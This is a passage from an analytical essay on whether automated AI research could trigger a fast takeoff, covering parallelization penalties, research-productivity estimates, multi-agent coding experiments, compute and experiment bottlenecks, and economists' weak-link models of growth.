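If λ is 0.5, the 27,000th worker on a problem adds about 1/330 as much as the first. If λ is 0.75, the 27,000th adds about 1/17 as much.

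Some penalty for adding researchers is almost unavoidable. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory with twice the workers and machines can always make the same goods twice, whereas a second copy of a research paper is nearly worthless. Researchers also have to keep one another informed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI, cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that communication grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form almost half a million.

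The same paper cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a computation. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of processors can finish it more than 20 times faster. The production function has no such limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress, so its results for a million-fold increase in researchers are much less trustworthy than its results for a tenfold increase.

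For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Each doubling of A, the productivity of the entire economy, then makes further progress about five times slower (2^2.4 is 5.3) unless research effort rises to compensate. At the 1.25% annual growth the paper assumes, productivity takes about 55 years to double. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip is a much smaller step, so the economy-wide β of 2.4 shouldn't be applied to a single technology.

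The essay uses these values to calculate how much research effort a century of progress in ten years would require. Effort would first have to jump about 21-fold to make progress ten times faster, then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace as ideas got harder to find, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If λ were 0.5, and β were lowered so that the equation still fitted past growth, the initial jump would be 100-fold and the total about 2,900-fold. In the essay's conservative scenario, total research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which would be enough even if the parallel penalty were much larger than the essay assumes.

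### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β comes from computer chips. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper also found similar declines in output per researcher in many other industries. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average cost of a skilled worker, so their measure also includes money spent on equipment, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains.

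Chip density doubled every two years for forty years, which makes 20 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. The huge increase in talent produced no acceleration, which seems to support the objection strongly, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grew much more slowly than chip density did. If better chips could themselves supply more chip researchers, the supply of researchers might easily outrun the growing difficulty, although new chip factories take years to build.

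Steady progress from a growing workforce also isn't enough to determine λ and β separately. If λ is 1, the 18-fold increase in effort offset an 18-fold increase in difficulty. If λ is 0.5, the larger workforce was only about four times as productive as the original one, and chips became only about four times as hard to improve. Both cases fit the record equally well and have the same ratio of λ to β, but they imply very different effects from suddenly adding a million researchers.

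Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find across the economy. They tracked American firms' patents over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its labour productivity stayed about as strong, but the part of firms' growth not explained by patents fell. EIG, a think tank, suggests that the causes may include slower spread of ideas between firms, slower labour force growth and regulation. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

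Patents are only a proxy for new ideas, and a firm can get more of them by splitting one invention into several applications. The steady link between patents and productivity makes it unlikely that all the extra patents come from splitting, but a patent can also help a firm by taking business from its rivals, which adds little to the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues could measure chip density directly, so the patent data don't overturn the finding on chips. If Fort and colleagues are right about the wider economy, copies would find new ideas more easily than the usual estimates imply, and the delays would come when other firms had to adopt those ideas. An AI company can use its own discoveries at once, so those delays matter less for a fast takeoff than for economic growth.

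### When hundreds of mathematicians arrived at once

A sudden influx of researchers is a more direct test of λ, because the field has no time to get much harder. After the Soviet Union collapsed, hundreds of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Borjas and Doran studied the effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' published less afterwards. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' work made up for this decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole produced much more.

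This is more likely to be because the number of university posts and journal pages hardly grew than because λ in mathematics is close to zero, which is the face-value reading. A mathematician who loses a post to a better candidate has less time for research, even if plenty of theorems remain to be proved. Copies don't need posts, so the Soviet case is weak evidence of how many of them could work usefully on mathematics. It does show that much of the talent that enters a field can be wasted.

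In chemistry, by contrast, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of Jewish chemists who had fled Nazi Germany, mostly because the newcomers drew other researchers into those fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites both studies as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research, but only the chemistry study gives that claim much support. In both cases the newcomers had trained in a different scientific tradition from their hosts. A thousand extra copies of a model the company already runs would bring less new knowledge.

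### Many minds or faster ones

Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game as a sign that human minds combine badly. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part and had 24 hours to vote on each move, with suggestions from four strong young players and a busy online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other game, and most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own. So the crowd played far better than its typical member, but 50,000 people together still did not match Kasparov. A vote picks the most popular move, which is the best move only if enough voters can recognise it. Chess is also hard to divide among many people, because nobody can settle on move 30 until both sides have played move 29.

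Faster thinking avoids this problem, because a single fast thinker has nobody to consult and no one else's work to duplicate. If N copies each think s times as fast as a person, the amount of useful thinking is proportional to s × N^λ, where λ reduces only the contribution of extra copies. Suppose a company's chips can run either a million copies at human speed or 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed. If λ is 0.5, the million slow copies do 1,000 times as much useful thinking as one person, and the 10,000 fast copies do 10,000 times as much. The company gets ten times as much from the same chips by running fewer, faster copies. This advantage applies only to thinking, because a copy that designs an experiment in a minute may still have to wait a week for the result.

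The penalty on N may differ between people and copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent parallel penalty comes from a fall in average ability. The ablest people go into research first, so a growing profession has to recruit less able ones. The millionth copy is as able as the first, so λ for copies would be closer to 1.

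But copies also think alike, which reduces how much each one adds. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but expects developers to train more variety into teams of copies eventually. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### What are 330,000 copies worth?

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of λ. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In October 2027 OpenBrain runs 330,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any person, each at 57 times human speed. Multiplying these figures gives nearly 1.6 million years of research in one month. A critic who expects an even faster takeoff pointed out that a team of 100 top researchers would need more than 15,000 years to do that much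 work, and asked what all that effort was for.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the answer depends on the parallel penalty. A workforce of 330,000 is 3,300 times as large as a team of 100, but it might be only 50 times as productive. The month's work would then be worth about 240 years of the smaller team's time. That example corresponds to a λ of about 0.48. The figure would be about 2,100 years if λ were 0.75, and 54 years if λ were 0.3.

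They also disagreed about how much work superintelligence would take. The critic thought it needs a new approach to AI, and that once this approach does anything useful, a few dozen or a few hundred person-years would be enough to finish the job. The author estimated that frontier AI already takes hundreds or perhaps a few thousand person-years of research each year, and guessed that closing the remaining gap would take thousands at the very least. If the author is right, even 5,400 person-years, or 100 people working for 54 years, is a lot of work to do in a month.

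*AI 2027* assumes far less progress per added copy than these rates imply. In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies thinking about 50 times as fast as people, but its algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because it lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. The copies' speed alone could account for that gain, which would mean OpenBrain gets no net benefit from having hundreds of thousands of them instead of an ordinary research staff. So it would be unfair to say the scenario simply multiplies geniuses, though its forecast depends heavily on the assumed speed.

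### The slow corporation

It is easier to imagine how a company would do with too few researchers, all of them slow, than what 200,000 very fast ones would achieve. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post by Greenblatt and Lifland on the AI Futures Project's blog, uses the first case to estimate the second. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

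| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | Everyone as good as today's best |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If so, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be hopeless but AutomatedCorp would hardly beat NormalCorp has to explain why extra labour stops helping at just the size of today's workforce.

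The post allows for a heavy parallel penalty. It compares a fivefold cut in staff with a 50-fold increase because λ might be 0.7 for the cut and 0.3 for the increase, in which case either change would alter progress about threefold. Multiplying that threefold gain by the 50-fold difference in speed would make AutomatedCorp about 160 times as productive as NormalCorp, even before counting its better staff. Greenblatt's guess of 20 times is much lower, which allows for substantial limits other than labour.

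One weakness is that companies organise themselves around the resources they have. A firm built for thousands of people and a year of work would do very badly if it suddenly had only a week, partly because its methods would no longer suit it. We can't infer anything from that loss about how much a firm would gain from extra resources. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always been slow and had adapted, which would probably do less badly than Greenblatt supposes.

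Greenblatt also considers a farm, where cutting the water to a hundredth would ruin the crop but multiplying it by a hundred would hardly help. The post replies that AI researchers have increased their computing power more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without finding a narrow range in which one input stops mattering. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations* (2025) objected that the relevant limit is the number of experiments near the largest scale, which has not grown in the same way. The thought experiment can't settle this disagreement, because its numbers are guesses about imaginary companies. It is most useful against people who think the burden of proof lies entirely with those who expect a speed-up.

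### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can also test how much extra AI agents help by putting several on a task. The results matter beyond research speed because *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. The gains depended mostly on whether the task could be divided. On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent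 could already do about 45% of a task. In the production function, adding a researcher never reduces output, so the equation overstates what a team would achieve on the planning task at any positive λ.

Part of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from using more computation. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test of research questions. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the differences in performance. A single agent with four times the token budget might have closed much of the gap, although it would have taken longer.

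Two larger projects ran into the parallel penalty. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the coding company Cursor described agents that worked on a shared project as equals. Each had to reserve a file before changing it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most of them were waiting. Cursor got much further when some agents planned the work and others carried it out, and it could then run hundreds at once.

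In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The agents could easily divide the work while there were many separate bugs to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with an existing compiler, which let each agent look for bugs in different files. The agents eventually produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux.

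In both projects, extra agents were nearly useless until the method changed, though the models stayed the same. Operators can therefore raise λ by organising copies better. It is unclear whether they could keep doing so up to 300,000 copies. Companies have put thousands of agents on open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't answer the question, because a success by a thousand agents does not show how far a hundred would have got. Trammell says the question "has barely been studied" and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time and recording the group size at which the gains stop.

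### When would progress sustain itself?

A large workforce of copies could speed up AI research once and then run into harder and harder problems. An intelligence explosion requires each speed-up to lead to another. Once AI does all the research, R no longer depends on hiring. Better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers, so R rises with A. If the two rise in proportion, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates when λ is greater than β.

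*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) states this condition as λ/β > 1 and calls the ratio the returns to research effort. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The condition is equivalent to Ord's r exceeding 1, since r = 1 + λ − β in his equation. The values for the whole economy fall far short, giving a ratio of 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31. For AI software, however, Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the plausible range extends well below 1.

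Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast such a loop would run, using averages across the three areas of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation begins at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from replacing thousands of researchers with copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could supply the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers.

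A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that there is no parallel penalty and that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Taken literally, 1,000 times as many researchers would speed up progress almost 16,000-fold. The most likely explanation is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so the estimate attributes to researchers gains that came from computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the estimated returns upward.

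The effect of correcting λ depends on whether β changes too. If the estimated ratio of λ to β is right, so that λ is 0.75 and β is 0.54, the tenfold acceleration takes about 30 months instead of 17, which would still be a fast takeoff. If β is 1.01 and only λ is too high, the ratio falls to 0.74 and progress slows down. Records of steady growth constrain the ratio much better than either exponent separately, which is some reason to prefer the first correction. But if growth in computing power has inflated the estimate, the ratio is too high as well.

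A deeper problem is that the equation treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (October 2026) notes that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, all of which are needed. Better AI can do a larger share of the tasks (capability) or do more work per chip on the tasks it already does (efficiency).

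An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, there are more copies for the tasks AI can already do, but research is still held up by the tasks left to people. If only capability improves, a fixed number of copies has to cover more and more tasks. Each doubling of total research effort to date has to more than double both the work that a given stock of chips can do and the amount of research that the remaining human tasks allow. Tadepalli's central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, where anything above 1 is enough.

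The efficiency estimate is so close to the threshold that small errors can change the outcome. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from noisy data about past AI development. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. This partly supports the case for a takeoff, since it suggests that tasks AI can't do are less likely to stop the loop than a shortage of AI labour. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so both estimates could be too favourable.

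Both papers keep λ constant however large the workforce becomes. Trammell thinks it is more realistic to assume that the tools and methods available at any time limit how many researchers can be useful at once, and that this limit rises as the tools improve. If the limit rises as fast as the number of copies, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of copies but faster than the technology, an explosion still occurs, but it is slower. If it rises even more slowly, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks an explosion of some kind is still likely, and expects a large one-time gain from copies that start with the same knowledge and can read one another's logs.

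Ord raises a different doubt, about how long each round of improvement takes. In the equations AI improves continuously, but in practice a company has to train a model before that model can help build the next one, and Chan and colleagues note that training can take three months or more. Ord shows that if the length of a round can't shrink towards zero, A can't reach infinity on a finite date, however large the improvements become. But a takeoff can be fast without A reaching infinity. Eight three-month rounds fit into two years, and if each made AI research three times as productive, the total gain would be more than 6,000-fold.

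## What does progress need besides intelligence?

Most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, but the economist Tyler Cowen told Patel in a 2024 interview that "the intelligence required for that is not scarce". Engineers have known how to filter and chlorinate a city's water for more than a century. A town without clean water usually lacks money for pipes or a utility to maintain them, and a thousand brilliant engineers would supply neither. Cowen thinks rich countries are in a similar position with AI because they also lack things other than intelligence.

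This bottleneck version of the objection would apply even to AI copies that had no careers to protect, picked the right problems and never duplicated one another's work.

Cowen argues that growth depends on many inputs. When one becomes abundant, adding more of it helps less, and the others limit growth more. The constraints he mentions include energy, regulation and people who will fight to keep the world they grew up in. By his rough count, government, healthcare, education and non-profits make up half of the American economy, and he expects organisations that use AI badly to survive for about 30 years. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth, which would make the economy about 22% larger after 40 years than it would otherwise have been.

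Patel asked whether a world with a tenth as many people could support today's economy. Cowen said no, but he denied that adding people would help in proportion, because organisations often collapse when they shrink but don't improve by as much when they grow. The same objection applies to the SlowCorp thought experiment.

### Finding a solution and carrying it out

The methods for providing clean water are already known, and the difficulty is in carrying them out. A fast takeoff mostly requires discovering new methods, and only in AI research, where a company can use its own discoveries immediately.

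In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) writes that none of his views rest on pessimism about what AI models will be able to do. He points out that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread through the economy. But slow adoption by factories did not stop engineers from building better generators. AI could likewise far surpass human experts within two years and then take decades to change most workplaces.

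Cowen's argument from the O-ring model is more relevant to AI research. In this model, a team's worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. If people remain part of the team, they will soon be its worst performers, and most of the AI's extra ability will be wasted. He makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine does not have to work with people. Whether AI research is an exception depends on how much of it companies hand over to AI copies and how closely people check the results.

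New drugs are harder to classify. Cowen argues that if AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the rate at which the FDA, the American regulator, approves drugs would become the limit. Clinical trials are partly a legal requirement, but they are also how researchers find out whether a drug works, so a government that abolished the FDA would still need something like clinical trials.

Better discoveries can also make a solution easier to carry out. Amodei notes that malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it, whereas a single-dose vaccine would require only one visit. Mobile phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa without charity because people could buy them without waiting for a telephone company to run lines to their homes. So intelligence may help with delivery more than the example of water suggests, though someone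 would still have to pay for the vaccine and run the clinic.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes using the economic concept of marginal returns to ask how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so its marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei lists five things that could similarly keep the "marginal returns to intelligence" low.

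Experiments take time, however intelligent the researcher. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments can take months, and each experiment may depend on the result of the last. Researchers may also lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would face the same shortage. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and politics also slow progress, and Amodei blames them for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

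Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time as intelligence "routes around" them. For example, AI copies might develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, or help design a better accelerator. He forecasts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years' worth in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

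The forecast depends on his claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He gives three reasons: the same few people often make several of these discoveries, many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and many began as small projects that nobody thought promising. These reasons are weaker than he suggests. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money and better students, which would help with the next one even if the first was luck. His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, but he gives the same mistaken dates as Wolf, which exaggerate the delay. The tenfold figure is his guess, informed by his work in biology.

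### The arithmetic of a fixed input

How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily researchers can make do with less of the scarce input. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the number of experiments, with both set to 1 at the start. If they have equal weight, the pace of research is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

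The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With experiments fixed at 1, the maximum pace is then (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This maximum is 2 if σ is 0.5, and 2⁴, or 16, if σ is 0.8.

The table shows the pace of research, relative to the starting pace, when useful labour grows but experiments stay fixed. Useful labour is what remains after the parallel penalty.

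| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 8.3 | 17 | 32 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 14 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | 512 | Unlimited |

An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a laboratory that spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments, and always needs the same number of experiments. Instant thinking would therefore make research twice as fast. At 0.8, the laboratory can do without some experiments by designing the others better.

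At double speed, two years of research would produce what now takes four, which is hardly a takeoff. At 16 times the speed, the same two years would produce what now takes 32, if ideas did not get harder to find. A tenfold increase in labour gives similar results whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.8 or 1, so experience with the first few AI researchers will not show how much a million of them could do.

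Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies estimates from the rest of the economy to AI research. The estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speed-up of about 2 to 100 times. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI research to about five times its current pace.

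Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that these estimates fit AI. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but a takeoff could multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not faster or better ones. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model first and stop a bad experiment early, whereas a washing-machine factory cannot replace its assembly line with a tiny one. Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so the maximum speed-up would be at least 32-fold.

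That guess rests partly on conversations about what AI researchers could do with unlimited help, and they may easily overlook obstacles they have never reached. But a maximum as low as two is hard to reconcile with Patel's report that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks has doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. Forethought puts the chance of a very large software-driven explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines this as progress within a year, without extra chips, equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

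### Two estimates for AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on staff, wages, computing power and computing prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If laboratories use 2% more computing per employee when the price of computing falls by 1% relative to wages, the elasticity is 2.

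When Whitfill and Wu treated all research computing as one input, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could easily substitute for computing power. When they counted only experiments close in size to the company's largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

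The two results differ because the largest models grew quickly. The price of a calculation fell, but a near-frontier experiment needed so many more calculations that its total price rose faster than wages. The main question is therefore whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments to improve large models.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-sized experiments in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first is fragile too, because calculating the price of computing differently reduced it to 0.89, below the threshold of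 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow a roughly 300-fold speed-up.

Forethought offers some evidence against an elasticity near zero. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithms kept improving. The number of researchers also grew rapidly, which may have made up for the missing experiments. If so, labour can replace large experiments to some extent.

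Whitfill and Wu show that an elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration from software alone, unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. But a takeoff can be fast without accelerating forever. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process*, a LessWrong post, adds that a CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment and leaves out how today's discoveries affect tomorrow's inputs. If a new training method needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. The number of frontier-sized experiments would stay the same if the company chose to use the savings to make its largest model better instead.

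### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to economic growth. It treats production as a set of essential tasks, or "weak links". If AI can do some tasks without limit, and those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The laboratory in the earlier example is the case where s is one half.

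Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely might make up a third of GDP. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited supply of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Even unlimited automation of 95% of the economy would multiply output by about 3.6, because the remaining 5% would still need people.

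They also simulate future economic growth as automation spreads. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, American incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

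These forecasts depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks businesses had automated each year, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American private business. If ChatGPT's numbers were double the true ones, the estimate would fall to 0.1 points. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation much sooner than Jones does, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously economists take weak links.

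Jones and Tonetti make the simplifying assumption that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy. For a fast takeoff, this assumption matters more than the date of automation. It means that in their simulations, the difficulty of automating a kindergarten slows research as much as it slows everything else. That may be reasonable for science as a whole, but AI research relies far less on kindergarten teachers than the overall economy does.

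AI research could still have weak links. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AIs can't choose good hypotheses, the people who choose for them will be the bottleneck. But the "millions of geniuses" objection is about copies that match human experts, and an AI that couldn't choose good hypotheses wouldn't match them. This weak link is a reason to think such copies may arrive later, but it gives no reason to think they would achieve little once they arrived.

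### Can AI learn without the outside world?

A company full of AI researchers might also run short of real problems to practise on. Reed (2026) accepts in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI may automate AI research, but doubts that researchers shut inside a data centre could then create an AI that surpasses people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

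Reed argues that AI models become good at what they practise, and that companies have no record of people doing most jobs. The internet contains plenty of strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but a model trained on it learns to write convincing advice rather than to win. Programming is unusual because the text programmers produce is the work itself. Even a model that needed far fewer examples would fail if there were none.

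Reed thinks simulated practice would not solve this. The AI researchers could not grade a task they did not understand. Even in programming, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a widely used test. And nobody can simulate customers or voters accurately before they make their choices.

Patel responds to such doubts by arguing that AI research has good measurable proxies and that better learning methods tend to help in many fields at once. He concedes that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, still can't edit his videos. But it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between those two models.

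AI research may suit current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the new concepts it brings, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works. Patel therefore thinks working through a long list of small, well-defined questions would be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

The way companies train models today gives Reed some support. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that makes practice tasks for AI. To teach a model to handle a company buyout, for example, a buyout expert designs a realistic set of documents and a way to score the result. AI companies buy thousands of these tasks. They would not need so many if models learned new jobs as easily as people do. However, AI agents are now helping to make the tasks.

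Reed and Patel disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could invent a much better way to learn. One is possible, since a new human employee can become useful within months without thousands of practice buyouts. Reed replies that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell which learning method was best. Unfamiliar games and old scientific puzzles provide some variety, and a method that did well on hundreds of them would probably help with real jobs too, though it might still do badly at jobs that depend on judging what other people want.

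If Reed is right, AI could far surpass people at AI research and mathematics while remaining mediocre at sales. That would be an enormous change, though not a takeoff to AI beyond all human experts. The delay might also be fairly short. AI companies sell their models to the public, so the models are less isolated than Reed's data centre. What one copy learns from a customer could improve all the others if the customer agrees to share it.

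### Ways around a bottleneck

People who expect a fast takeoff often reply that capable agents would find ways around whatever held them back. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that automated AI engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* more modestly asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of Amodei's limits.

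Nobody can be confident of that, but finding and building a way around a bottleneck might take 20 years. The reply is more persuasive when it names a specific way around. In medicine, for example, intelligence could make trials fewer and smaller. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better understanding raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if regulators worked no faster. Cowen overlooks this gain when he argues that drug approval would become the limit.

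Trials of better drugs would also need fewer patients. The number required falls with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug with twice the benefit needs about a quarter as many. A trial of a drug twice as effective as lecanemab would have needed roughly 450 people instead of 1,795. Amodei blames much of the slowness of ordinary trials on drugs that barely work. His example of a faster process is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months.

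Waiting is harder to avoid. An operator could test a hundred drugs at once, which would produce more successes but would not bring the first one any sooner. A faster test saves time only after someone has checked it against the slow one. For example, researchers could judge an Alzheimer's drug by an early change in the blood, but to learn whether that change predicts slower dementia, somebody has to follow patients until their memory gets worse.

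AI researchers face the same problem when they use small models to predict how large ones will behave. A method that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one, and researchers can only find this out by doing a large training run. But such a run takes weeks or months, so they could correct a bad shortcut several times during a two-year takeoff, while a medical researcher might not finish checking one in that time.

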